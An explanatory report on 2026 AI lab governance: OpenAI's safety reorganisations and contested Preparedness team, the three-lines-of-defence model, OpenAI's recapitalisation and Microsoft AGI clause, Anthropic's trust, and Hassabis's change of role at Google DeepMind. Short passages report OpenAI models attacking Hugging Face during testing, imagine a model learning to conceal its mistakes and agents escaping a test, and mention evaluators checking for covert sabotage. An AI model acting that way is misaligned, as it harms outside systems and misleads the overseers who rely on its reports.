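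OpenAI's Mission Alignment team did different work from Superalignment, although their names are similar and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor. Superalignment ran experiments on controlling AI systems, whereas Mission Alignment worked to keep the company faithful to its stated purpose. OpenAI's technical research on alignment continued elsewhere in the company after the seven-person Mission Alignment team closed.

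OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness when their heads resigned, so the loss of a leader explains those closures fairly well. It does not explain the closure of Mission Alignment, because Achiam was still at OpenAI. It is hard to tell from the three closures whether OpenAI expected AGI soon. A company that no longer did would have little use for such teams, but one that expected it very soon might want everyone working directly on its next model.

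### The reporting line moves twice in 2026

When Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security in March 2026, safety reportedly went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Brockman. Altman attributed the change to his own workload, which leaves unclear whether he thought safety belonged under research or only needed to hand it to someone.

In July Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relied on a report in Wired, he wrote that demands on safety were growing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence", with shorter gaps between releases, and that this had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report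 to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, points out that Glaese herself reports to Chen.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues the same week that he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run the department since 2024. Chen thanked him publicly, but neither seems to have said whether he left because of the new structure. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head under Glaese while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement.

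By 18 August OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". No later announcement appears to name anyone else, so she probably still holds the post.

Other senior people left at about the same time. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had gone by mid-August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Wired reported that month that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. Axios described the company's wider turnover as preparation for the share listing, and one of its sources called it the overdue removal of executives who had performed badly. That may be true of the sales leadership, but OpenAI gave no such reason for the changes in safety.

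Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* offered two possible explanations for the July change. The generous one is that the industry is young, so the points at which a model needs checking keep changing and the company's structure has to change with them. The other is that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster and came up with a reason afterwards. Gizmodo acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for the second explanation.

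### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

Preparedness had already changed leaders several times. Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from MIT, set it up in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to another research job (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela later held the post, but by spring 2025 he had left it to work on healthcare uses of AI. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to lead the team in February 2026.

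In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its responsibilities, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. According to Adnkronos' summary of the report, *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement.

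On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, telling several publications, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget wrote in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that it understood the only change to be that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. It apologised for its original story, which had repeated the Financial Times's claim. When Constantin (2026) added OpenAI's denial to her article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

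Both sides agree that specialists within existing teams are responsible for the separate risks, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. That depends partly on what "team" means. Preparedness still exists under Jain if a team is a group of people with a common manager, but it probably no longer exists if a team needs a head with no other job, since Jain is also responsible for the rest of safety.

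Constantin was more concerned that no single team now looks at all the risks together. This could matter when a danger involves more than one subject. An attack by agents that have escaped from a test, for example, depends on their hacking skill and their willingness to act without permission. A cyber specialist might judge the skill correctly and assume that a colleague was assessing the willingness. Jain may well combine the findings herself, but she has less time for it than someone working on it full-time.

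The Financial Times report tied the change to "streamlining" before the listing. If that is right, the reorganisation had an ordinary commercial purpose. Scandinaro's new subject is the only part that suggests concern about systems close to or beyond AGI, though reassigning one person is a small commitment for a company.

### What departing staff said, and OpenAI's replies

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches and helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, resigned in the autumn and explained why in The Atlantic. He objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear (CNA, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*). He thought OpenAI should learn from nuclear power and aviation, which build in enough redundancy that one mistake or broken part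 does not cause a disaster (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). Robinson blamed the company's culture and speed. A different reporting line would not by itself give staff more time between launches.

OpenAI replied that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It had already delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra while it tested safeguards, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back.

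OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns". The three dispute this and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. They had warned colleagues that new model designs might make AI systems more capable but harder to understand and control.

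Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has good reason to protect its designs, and safety researchers sometimes need outside advice on them. But the case shows how much internal critics depend on whom they report to, because an employee who can't discuss a problem outside the company has to persuade its managers.

Mądry, a former safety leader, left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on how AI could transform the economy, and announced on 19 October that he was coming back. He wrote that AI progress had since entered a different regime, and that solving the safety problems of more capable systems had to become a central priority, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). He works with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who had asked him to return to help with questions about the pace of AI progress and what it should mean for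 OpenAI's strategy. Altman welcomed him back and referred to the challenges "as we confront superintelligence", quoted in La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). Pachocki's request is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders expect than the closing of any team, because he sought out a particular person for a problem he considered urgent. Mądry's return also places another senior safety figure alongside the leaders of research.

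### Early access or independence

In arguing for integration, Chen told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. For example, a safety team might discover two weeks before a launch that a model conceals its mistakes. Developers may have caused this months earlier by choosing a reward that gave the model credit for answers that merely looked correct. So close to the launch, the team can only ask for a delay, add monitoring, or accept the problem. A safety researcher working with the developers could have changed the reward before the model learned to conceal its mistakes.

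The attack on Hugging Face strengthens this argument, because it happened during testing. A team that checks models only when they are about to be released would have been too late. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before public release.

Critics of the July change argued that a safety team inside research has less independence, and so less power to delay or block a product, according to The Next Web. Glaese, for example, leads alignment research and also manages the people who test whether the models are safe. If Jain's staff found that an alignment method had failed, they would have to report it to the executive responsible for that method. If Glaese disagreed with them, their next appeal would be to Chen, whose researchers want to finish the model. Even if everyone involved were honest, Altman could hear a milder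 version of the problem than Jain's staff had found.

In 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable opinion inside a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives. This creates a risk that safety staff who work closely with researchers every day will come to share their optimism without anyone pressuring them.

Independence also has drawbacks, because researchers can easily ignore a separate safety team or show it a model only when the model is nearly finished. Superalignment had its own name, two famous leaders and a public promise of compute, but it still struggled to get chips. It is an imperfect example because one of those leaders, Sutskever, was also OpenAI's chief scientist, so the team was hardly separate from research.

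Reporting to Chen also keeps safety staff out of the organisation that sells OpenAI's products, which Brockman runs. This separation is relevant to Leike's complaint in 2024, which was about products. The arrangement for security is less reassuring. If security still reports to Brockman, he has to weigh the cost of protecting OpenAI's systems against the pressure to sell access to them.

OpenAI's pauses since July show that an integrated structure can slow the company down. But the pauses followed a widely reported attack, and executives had strong reasons to be careful no matter who the safety teams reported to. A better test would be a case where safety staff delayed a profitable model over a problem that nobody outside OpenAI knew about. Such cases may exist, but the public would rarely learn of them.

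### The three lines of defence

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades, since traders earn money by taking risks and someone has to be able to stop them. Many banks use a system called the three lines of defence. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out how an AI company could apply it:

- The first line consists of the people whose work creates the risk, such as researchers and product developers. They and their managers are responsible for keeping it under control.
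- The second line consists of risk specialists, who advise the developers, monitor them and challenge their decisions.
- The third line is internal audit. Auditors check whether the developers and the risk specialists are doing their jobs, and report to the board of directors so that executives can't suppress their findings.

Schuett argued that dividing the work in this way could expose risks that nobody was responsible for and help a board supervise its executives. OpenAI's safety staff don't fit neatly into the scheme because they both help build models and evaluate them. Heidecke's responsibilities included model alignment and reward systems based on written rules, which are part of building a model, as well as testing for dangerous capabilities, which means judging what others have built. Safety staff who help build a model benefit from working closely with its developers, but evaluating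 it requires more independence from them.

| Period | Managers above the head of safety | Lowest manager responsible for both research and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Until March 2026 | Altman | Altman |
| March to July 2026 | Chen, Altman | Chen |
| Since July 2026 | Glaese, Chen, Altman | Glaese |

Altman had commercial reasons to favour a launch, but he also answered to the board. Chen and Glaese may now settle disputes between researchers and safety staff before he hears of them. Under Schuett's scheme, this is a much bigger problem for the specialists who evaluate dangerous capabilities than for those who help design the training.

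The July structure does not necessarily break the model's rules. The Institute of Internal Auditors revised them in 2020 to let companies combine managing risks with advising and challenging those who manage them, but it still required auditors to be independent of management. By that standard, a company whose risk specialists report to its developers relies more on whoever checks both.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. Directors can overrule executives but can act only on the information they have. Schuett argued in a later paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, that boards therefore need their own auditors.

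The experience of banks is a warning against expecting too much from any organisation chart. Many had risk departments and auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, but Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, writing for the Financial Stability Institute in 2015, found that risk specialists had often lacked independence and often lacked expertise. Moving AI safety staff away from research could make them more independent but, over time, less expert. Arndorfer and Minto proposed adding regulators and external auditors as a fourth line of defence.

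On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to investigate, among other things, whether models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of assessors but argued that they have less access than Altman pledged in September, when he matched Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

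These assessors don't report to Glaese or Chen, so they have an independence that Jain's staff lack. But OpenAI still controls much of what they can see and publish. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly.

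## OpenAI and Anthropic: corporate forms and contracts written with AGI in mind

A nonprofit foundation oversees OpenAI's executives and can replace the company's directors or stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI settled on this structure in October 2025, after two state attorneys general had pressed it to drop a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once made valuable rights depend on whether AGI had been achieved, but the companies removed most of those terms in April 2026. At Anthropic, an independent trust chooses much of the board. Both companies say that advanced AI needs an unusual kind of company, but their need for investors also explains many details of these arrangements. Each raised more than $100 billion in 2026.

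### The nonprofit and the profit caps

OpenAI's founders registered it as a nonprofit because they wanted AGI to benefit all of humanity, and a nonprofit has no shareholders who could claim the profits. But a nonprofit also can't raise money by selling shares, which became a problem as training grew more expensive. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

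At an ordinary company such a cap would rarely matter, since someone who invested $10 million could still take out $1 billion. It made sense only for a company that might become more valuable than any before it, and OpenAI's leaders thought AGI could make OpenAI that valuable. The nonprofit would then receive most of the wealth and could use it for everyone else's benefit.

### What replaced the caps

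In October 2024, Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing OpenAI's plans to free its business from its nonprofit's oversight. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, persuaded OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and both let a revised plan go ahead a year after her review began.

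Under that plan OpenAI recapitalised, which means its owners exchanged their old stakes for new ones. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All shareholders now own ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

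In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". It would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. His claim is reasonable, because under the old structure the nonprofit had to wait for major resources until investors reached their profit caps.

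The nonprofit loses most from the exchange if OpenAI's returns are very large, which is the outcome the caps were designed for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caps added up to $300 billion. If OpenAI eventually returned $200 billion to its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms and would receive $52 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI returned $3 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $780 billion instead of $2.7 trillion. The nonprofit does better under the new terms only if OpenAI returns less than about $405 billion. This example leaves out the warrant, which would narrow the gap, and future share sales, which would shrink the foundation's 26% stake.

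A nonprofit board that expected AGI to produce trillions of dollars therefore had a good reason to keep the caps. It could reasonably have given them up only if it thought OpenAI couldn't raise enough money to build AGI under the caps, or if it doubted that AGI would produce that much.

### What the foundation can stop

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the foundation's powers. The foundation's Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, which allows directors to weigh the two against each other.

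The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation rather than the company. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The main weakness is that the foundation and the company have almost the same directors. After the recapitalisation, Altman and every other foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance", and promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the foundation's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its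 values on the business.

The nonprofit had tried to use its power once, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. The episode supports Weissman's doubts because it shows that the legal right to dismiss an executive gives a board little power when employees and a major investor take his side.

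Some of the remaining protection comes from California's attorney general, who must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto. The foundation's board may also decide to give up its Class N shares. CalMatters (2025) asked OpenAI how it would protect the foundation's independence and received no reply.

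Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, welcomed the rule that safety decisions must be based only on the mission, though it still thought the new structure was contrary to OpenAI's mission. The rule's value depends on what counts as a safety issue, since executives could describe a hurried launch as a purely commercial decision. But the California agreement applies the rule to everything the committee decides, so the committee can probably bring a launch under the rule by taking the matter up.

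### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, wanted a court to undo much of this. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and Microsoft also risked having to pay the foundation up to $150 billion, Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR.

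On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the case ended before the jurors could consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. OpenAI therefore can't claim that a court approved its change of form. Three weeks later, Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) reported in *OpenAI files for IPO* that Musk's lawyer had said he would appeal.

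### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft could profit from the steps towards AGI, but would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The nonprofit would then decide what to do with it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this limit through seven years of announcements.

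OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, according to Fortune (2025). This gave it leverage over its partner Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

An agreement from 2023 seems to have reduced that danger. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under its terms, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. This is a poor definition of intelligence, because a system that could do most human work might fail the test if competition had pushed prices down, while a less general one could pass by selling well. But it made sense as protection for Microsoft, since OpenAI could not cut it off until OpenAI had technology capable of generating the capped returns in full.

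The restructuring of October 2025 needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft used that to negotiate better terms. The new contract, which OpenAI (2025) announced the same day, required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement did not name the experts or describe their test. Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models until 2032, even if they reached AGI. It also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and soon formed its own superintelligence team to do so.

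On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement confirming that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that made most of the process irrelevant.

| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | After the amendment of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
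| Developers' access to OpenAI's models | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with some exceptions | Through any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever the technology achieves, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
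| Limits on the computing power Microsoft may use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The AGI clause no longer affects payments or exclusivity, but it may still affect Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods. Willison concluded that the clause was dead, and The Decoder reported that it was gone, but the companies may have left the term on research methods in place. If so, a verified declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's access to them before 2030. The October terms included models that OpenAI builds only for research or internal use in this category, and those could become its most valuable models if AI systems start doing much of the work of developing AI.

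In September 2026, Brockman said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration to that effect could have started a process that ended payments to Microsoft, but by the time he spoke, the amendment had made those payments independent of any such declaration. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, as The Decoder pointed out, and two months later he signed a contract that used the term to decide who owned what.

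### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of a nonprofit parent. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. It was originally scheduled to choose one of five directors, then two and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined.

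Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trustees choose new members in consultation with the company. They have added Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic praised for his background in law, governance and international affairs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

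Under the prospectus, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it fully controls only three of the seven seats. Shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must approve that person's appointment or removal, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders are likely to control that committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

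The seven founders also control the shareholders' three seats. They hold, through their own company, a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which leaves public investors with 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders can therefore ignore demands for quicker profits, and they may need to. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years after listing asking investors for patience.

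NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly and would have to work through the board. If the trustees wanted to replace him after a dispute over safety, and directors voted with whoever had chosen them, the trust's three directors would oppose the founders' three and the seventh would decide. If the seventh director sided with Amodei, the trust would need the committee's consent to replace that director.

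Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. Public investors can't change the arrangement alone. Employees have their own Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no claim on profits.

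There is a reasonable case for such an override, because the trustees choose their own successors and someone should be able to act if they prove incompetent or pursue aims of their own. But a trust matters most when it disagrees with the people running the company, and at Anthropic those people need only their employees' support to override it. The trust will gain power when enough founders leave and the Class F share disappears, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on.

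On paper, OpenAI's foundation is much stronger than Anthropic's trust, since it appoints every director and two attorneys general oversee it. No state official has the same role at Anthropic, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, because they don't sit on the board they are meant to supervise, whereas nearly all of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

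### Preparing for AGI or raising money

OpenAI was open about its financial motive. When it announced an earlier version of the plan, it said the plan would "enable us to raise the capital required to accomplish our mission". The company stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it missed a deadline at the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. Five months after the change, it raised $122 billion. Investors like ordinary shares, and any company with OpenAI's costs would have wanted to offer them.

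The foundation's safety powers mostly show what the two attorneys general wanted, rather than how OpenAI was preparing for AGI. Jennings secured them as conditions of letting the deal proceed, and OpenAI's first proposal would have removed the nonprofit's oversight. However, OpenAI's board had given the safety committee its authority in September 2024, before Jennings opened her review, which is some evidence that OpenAI was also preparing on its own initiative.

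The Microsoft contract is more interesting evidence, because two well-advised companies negotiated it with money at stake. Microsoft probably would not have asked for rights to models built after AGI if it had thought a declaration before 2032 was impossible. But it had reason to fear an early declaration whether or not it expected AGI itself. The amendment is just as ambiguous. Two companies that thought AGI was close might remove a vague term to avoid an expensive dispute, but so might two companies that only wanted predictable accounts before OpenAI's listing. Microsoft's announcement stressed certainty and flexibility, which fits either explanation.

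Anthropic's experience weakens the excuse that labs must drop safeguards because investors won't accept them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to net about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale alongside it, even though the public got a minority of the votes. That doesn't prove investors would also have accepted capped returns, because Anthropic never asked them to.

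The founders' special share is little evidence of planning for AGI, because the founders of Google and Meta kept control in a similar way when they listed. The trust is harder to explain as an ordinary business decision, because a company interested only in money has little reason to let outsiders choose its directors, although promising to do so may have helped Anthropic recruit people who had left OpenAI over safety. Anthropic's founders set up the trust three years before the listing, when they could easily have done without it, so it is better evidence of concern about powerful AI than anything in OpenAI's recapitalisation. However, they kept a way to overrule the trust, so it does not yet have the final say.

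## Google DeepMind: the chief executive steps aside to work on AGI

Google created Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging its two main AI research groups, and later moved other teams into it, including the one that makes the Gemini app. Demis Hassabis ran the lab until 5 August 2026, when he told staff that AGI felt close and that he was giving up daily management to focus on the big picture. But he had reportedly been passing his duties to his successor for a year, and Google's flagship model was already more than a month late. Four of Google's best-known researchers left on the day of his announcement to found their own company.

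### How the lab grew

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and kept running it from London after Google bought it in 2014 for around $650 million. Jeff Dean, already a revered engineer at Google, co-founded an American research group, Google Brain, in 2011. The two groups worked separately until OpenAI's ChatGPT caught Google off guard in late 2022, according to Cai in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged them within five months.

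In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that AI was advancing faster than ever, and that a single team with Google's computing power would build more capable systems more safely. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis emphasised AGI more. He recalled that many people in 2010 had thought general AI was decades away, and wrote that it could now help bring about one of the greatest transformations in history. He also wanted work to move faster and decisions to be simpler.

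Hassabis was interested in AGI long before the merger, but competition alone could explain it. Google was paying for two separate groups of top researchers while a much smaller company took the lead.

Hassabis became chief executive of the new lab. Dean became Google's chief scientist. His first big project was a series of models that could handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, which became Gemini. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind since its early days, led a new board that oversaw the lab's research.

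Pichai made further changes over the next two years. He explained two of them in the staff memos *Building for our AI future* and *The AI opportunity* (2024). Reuters (2025) saw the memo about Kavukcuoglu's promotion.

| Date | Change | Pichai's reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Teams in Google Research that built models joined Google DeepMind | To do the work that needs most compute in one place, and give product teams a single source of models |
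| October 2024 | The Gemini app team joined Google DeepMind | To get feedback to researchers sooner and new models to users faster |
| June 2025 | Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, also became Google's chief AI architect and moved from London to California | To bring models into products faster |

Pichai's reasons were all about speed and coordination, not AGI. The changes also made Hassabis, who had taken over a research lab, responsible for a consumer app by the end of 2024. From June 2025, Hassabis's chief technology officer reported directly to Pichai for part of his work.

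### The memos of 5 August

Pichai and Hassabis (2026) published their messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wanted to speed up Google's work on frontier models while also working to "shape the future of AGI and science". Kavukcuoglu would lead the work on models, and Hassabis would concentrate on AGI and science. According to the full text in Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role, and that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on matters outside the company.

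Hassabis wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life, that it now felt "close at hand", and that it was critical to get the next steps right. "With this backdrop", he had decided to hand over daily operations (quoted in Gruber, 2026). He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that he would work on research and strategy about AGI's effects on society and would have few direct reports. He would also advise Pichai on AGI and Kavukcuoglu on the lab's work, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

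Pichai wrote that the role would let Hassabis put his "full attention" on AGI. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement, because Hassabis remained chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, and planned to spend more time there. On X the same day, Hassabis (2026) described his new role as long-term strategy and faster scientific breakthroughs, with Isomorphic as his example. He may see curing disease as the main purpose of AGI, but the time he spends on new drugs still leaves him less time to work on how society should handle AGI.

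Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, not chief executive, and reports to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. He also mentioned AGI in his own memo, but as a reason to work faster. He wanted a clear path to delivering the planned Gemini models on the way to AGI, and wrote that the lab must operate with "absolute intention and velocity", as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

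Hassabis therefore gave up the power to decide how the lab uses its staff and chips and when it finishes a model. He can still advise Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, who make those decisions. His advice probably carries weight after 16 years at DeepMind, but they are free to ignore it.

### Discovery Loop

Dean left after 27 years at Google to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, with three colleagues: Sanjay Ghemawat, who had worked with him on much of the infrastructure behind Google's search engine; Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain; and Oriol Vinyals, who had been one of the leaders of Gemini. Google is a founding investor. It also supplies cloud computing and plans to collaborate with the company on research. The Innermost Loop newsletter's *Welcome to August 5, 2026* (2026) reported that Google's contribution included a year of compute.

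Discovery Loop's founders want to automate the whole cycle of research. In machine learning, for example, a system might propose a change to how a model learns, train a model with that change, analyse the results and use them to choose its next experiment. They will start with large machine-learning experiments and later try the same method in other sciences and engineering, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*.

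This plan is close to recursive self-improvement, since a system that improves machine-learning methods could improve itself. It seems odd for a lab that considers AGI close to let four such people do this work elsewhere. But Google may have had no way to keep them, and its investment and research partnership give it some share in whatever they find.

Dean gave a different reason for leaving. He told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which is harder at a company with public shareholders. That reason does not depend on how soon he expects AGI. Founders also usually own a much larger share of a new company than employees own of an established one.

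The departures were a bigger loss to Gemini than to the lab's management. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, writes that Dean had few direct reports and did not run a major division. But he, Vinyals and Noam Shazeer had led Gemini's development together until recently. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June, so all three were gone by the evening of 5 August.

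### Does the nearness of AGI explain Hassabis's decision?

Hassabis's stated reason for stepping aside fits the work he chose. If he were only tired, he could have retired or gone to Isomorphic full-time, but he also took on research into AGI's effects on society. He was interested in that subject long before Google's recent difficulties.

One objection to stepping aside is that someone who expects AGI soon, and worries about how it will turn out, should want to keep running the lab that may build it. If Gemini becomes the first AGI, the head of Google DeepMind will have more say over its training and release than any adviser will.

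Hassabis may have thought Kavukcuoglu would handle the models well and that the neglected problems were outside the lab. The Innermost Loop reported that he had proposed an industry body for AI safety modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Such a body would need OpenAI and Anthropic to cooperate, and someone who is not competing with them every day may find it easier to persuade them.

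How much Hassabis sacrificed by giving up control of one of the world's leading AI labs depends on how much he wanted the job. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody had pushed him out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Over at least a year, he had gradually stepped back from running Gemini day to day and left more of it to Kavukcuoglu. His memo supports this account, since he wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands "as they have been for a while".

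If Hassabis would have left the post anyway, his departure is weak evidence of when he expects AGI. His choice of what to do next is better evidence, but he might have made it simply because he prefers science and big questions to running a consumer app.

### The late model, the lost staff and the move to Mountain View

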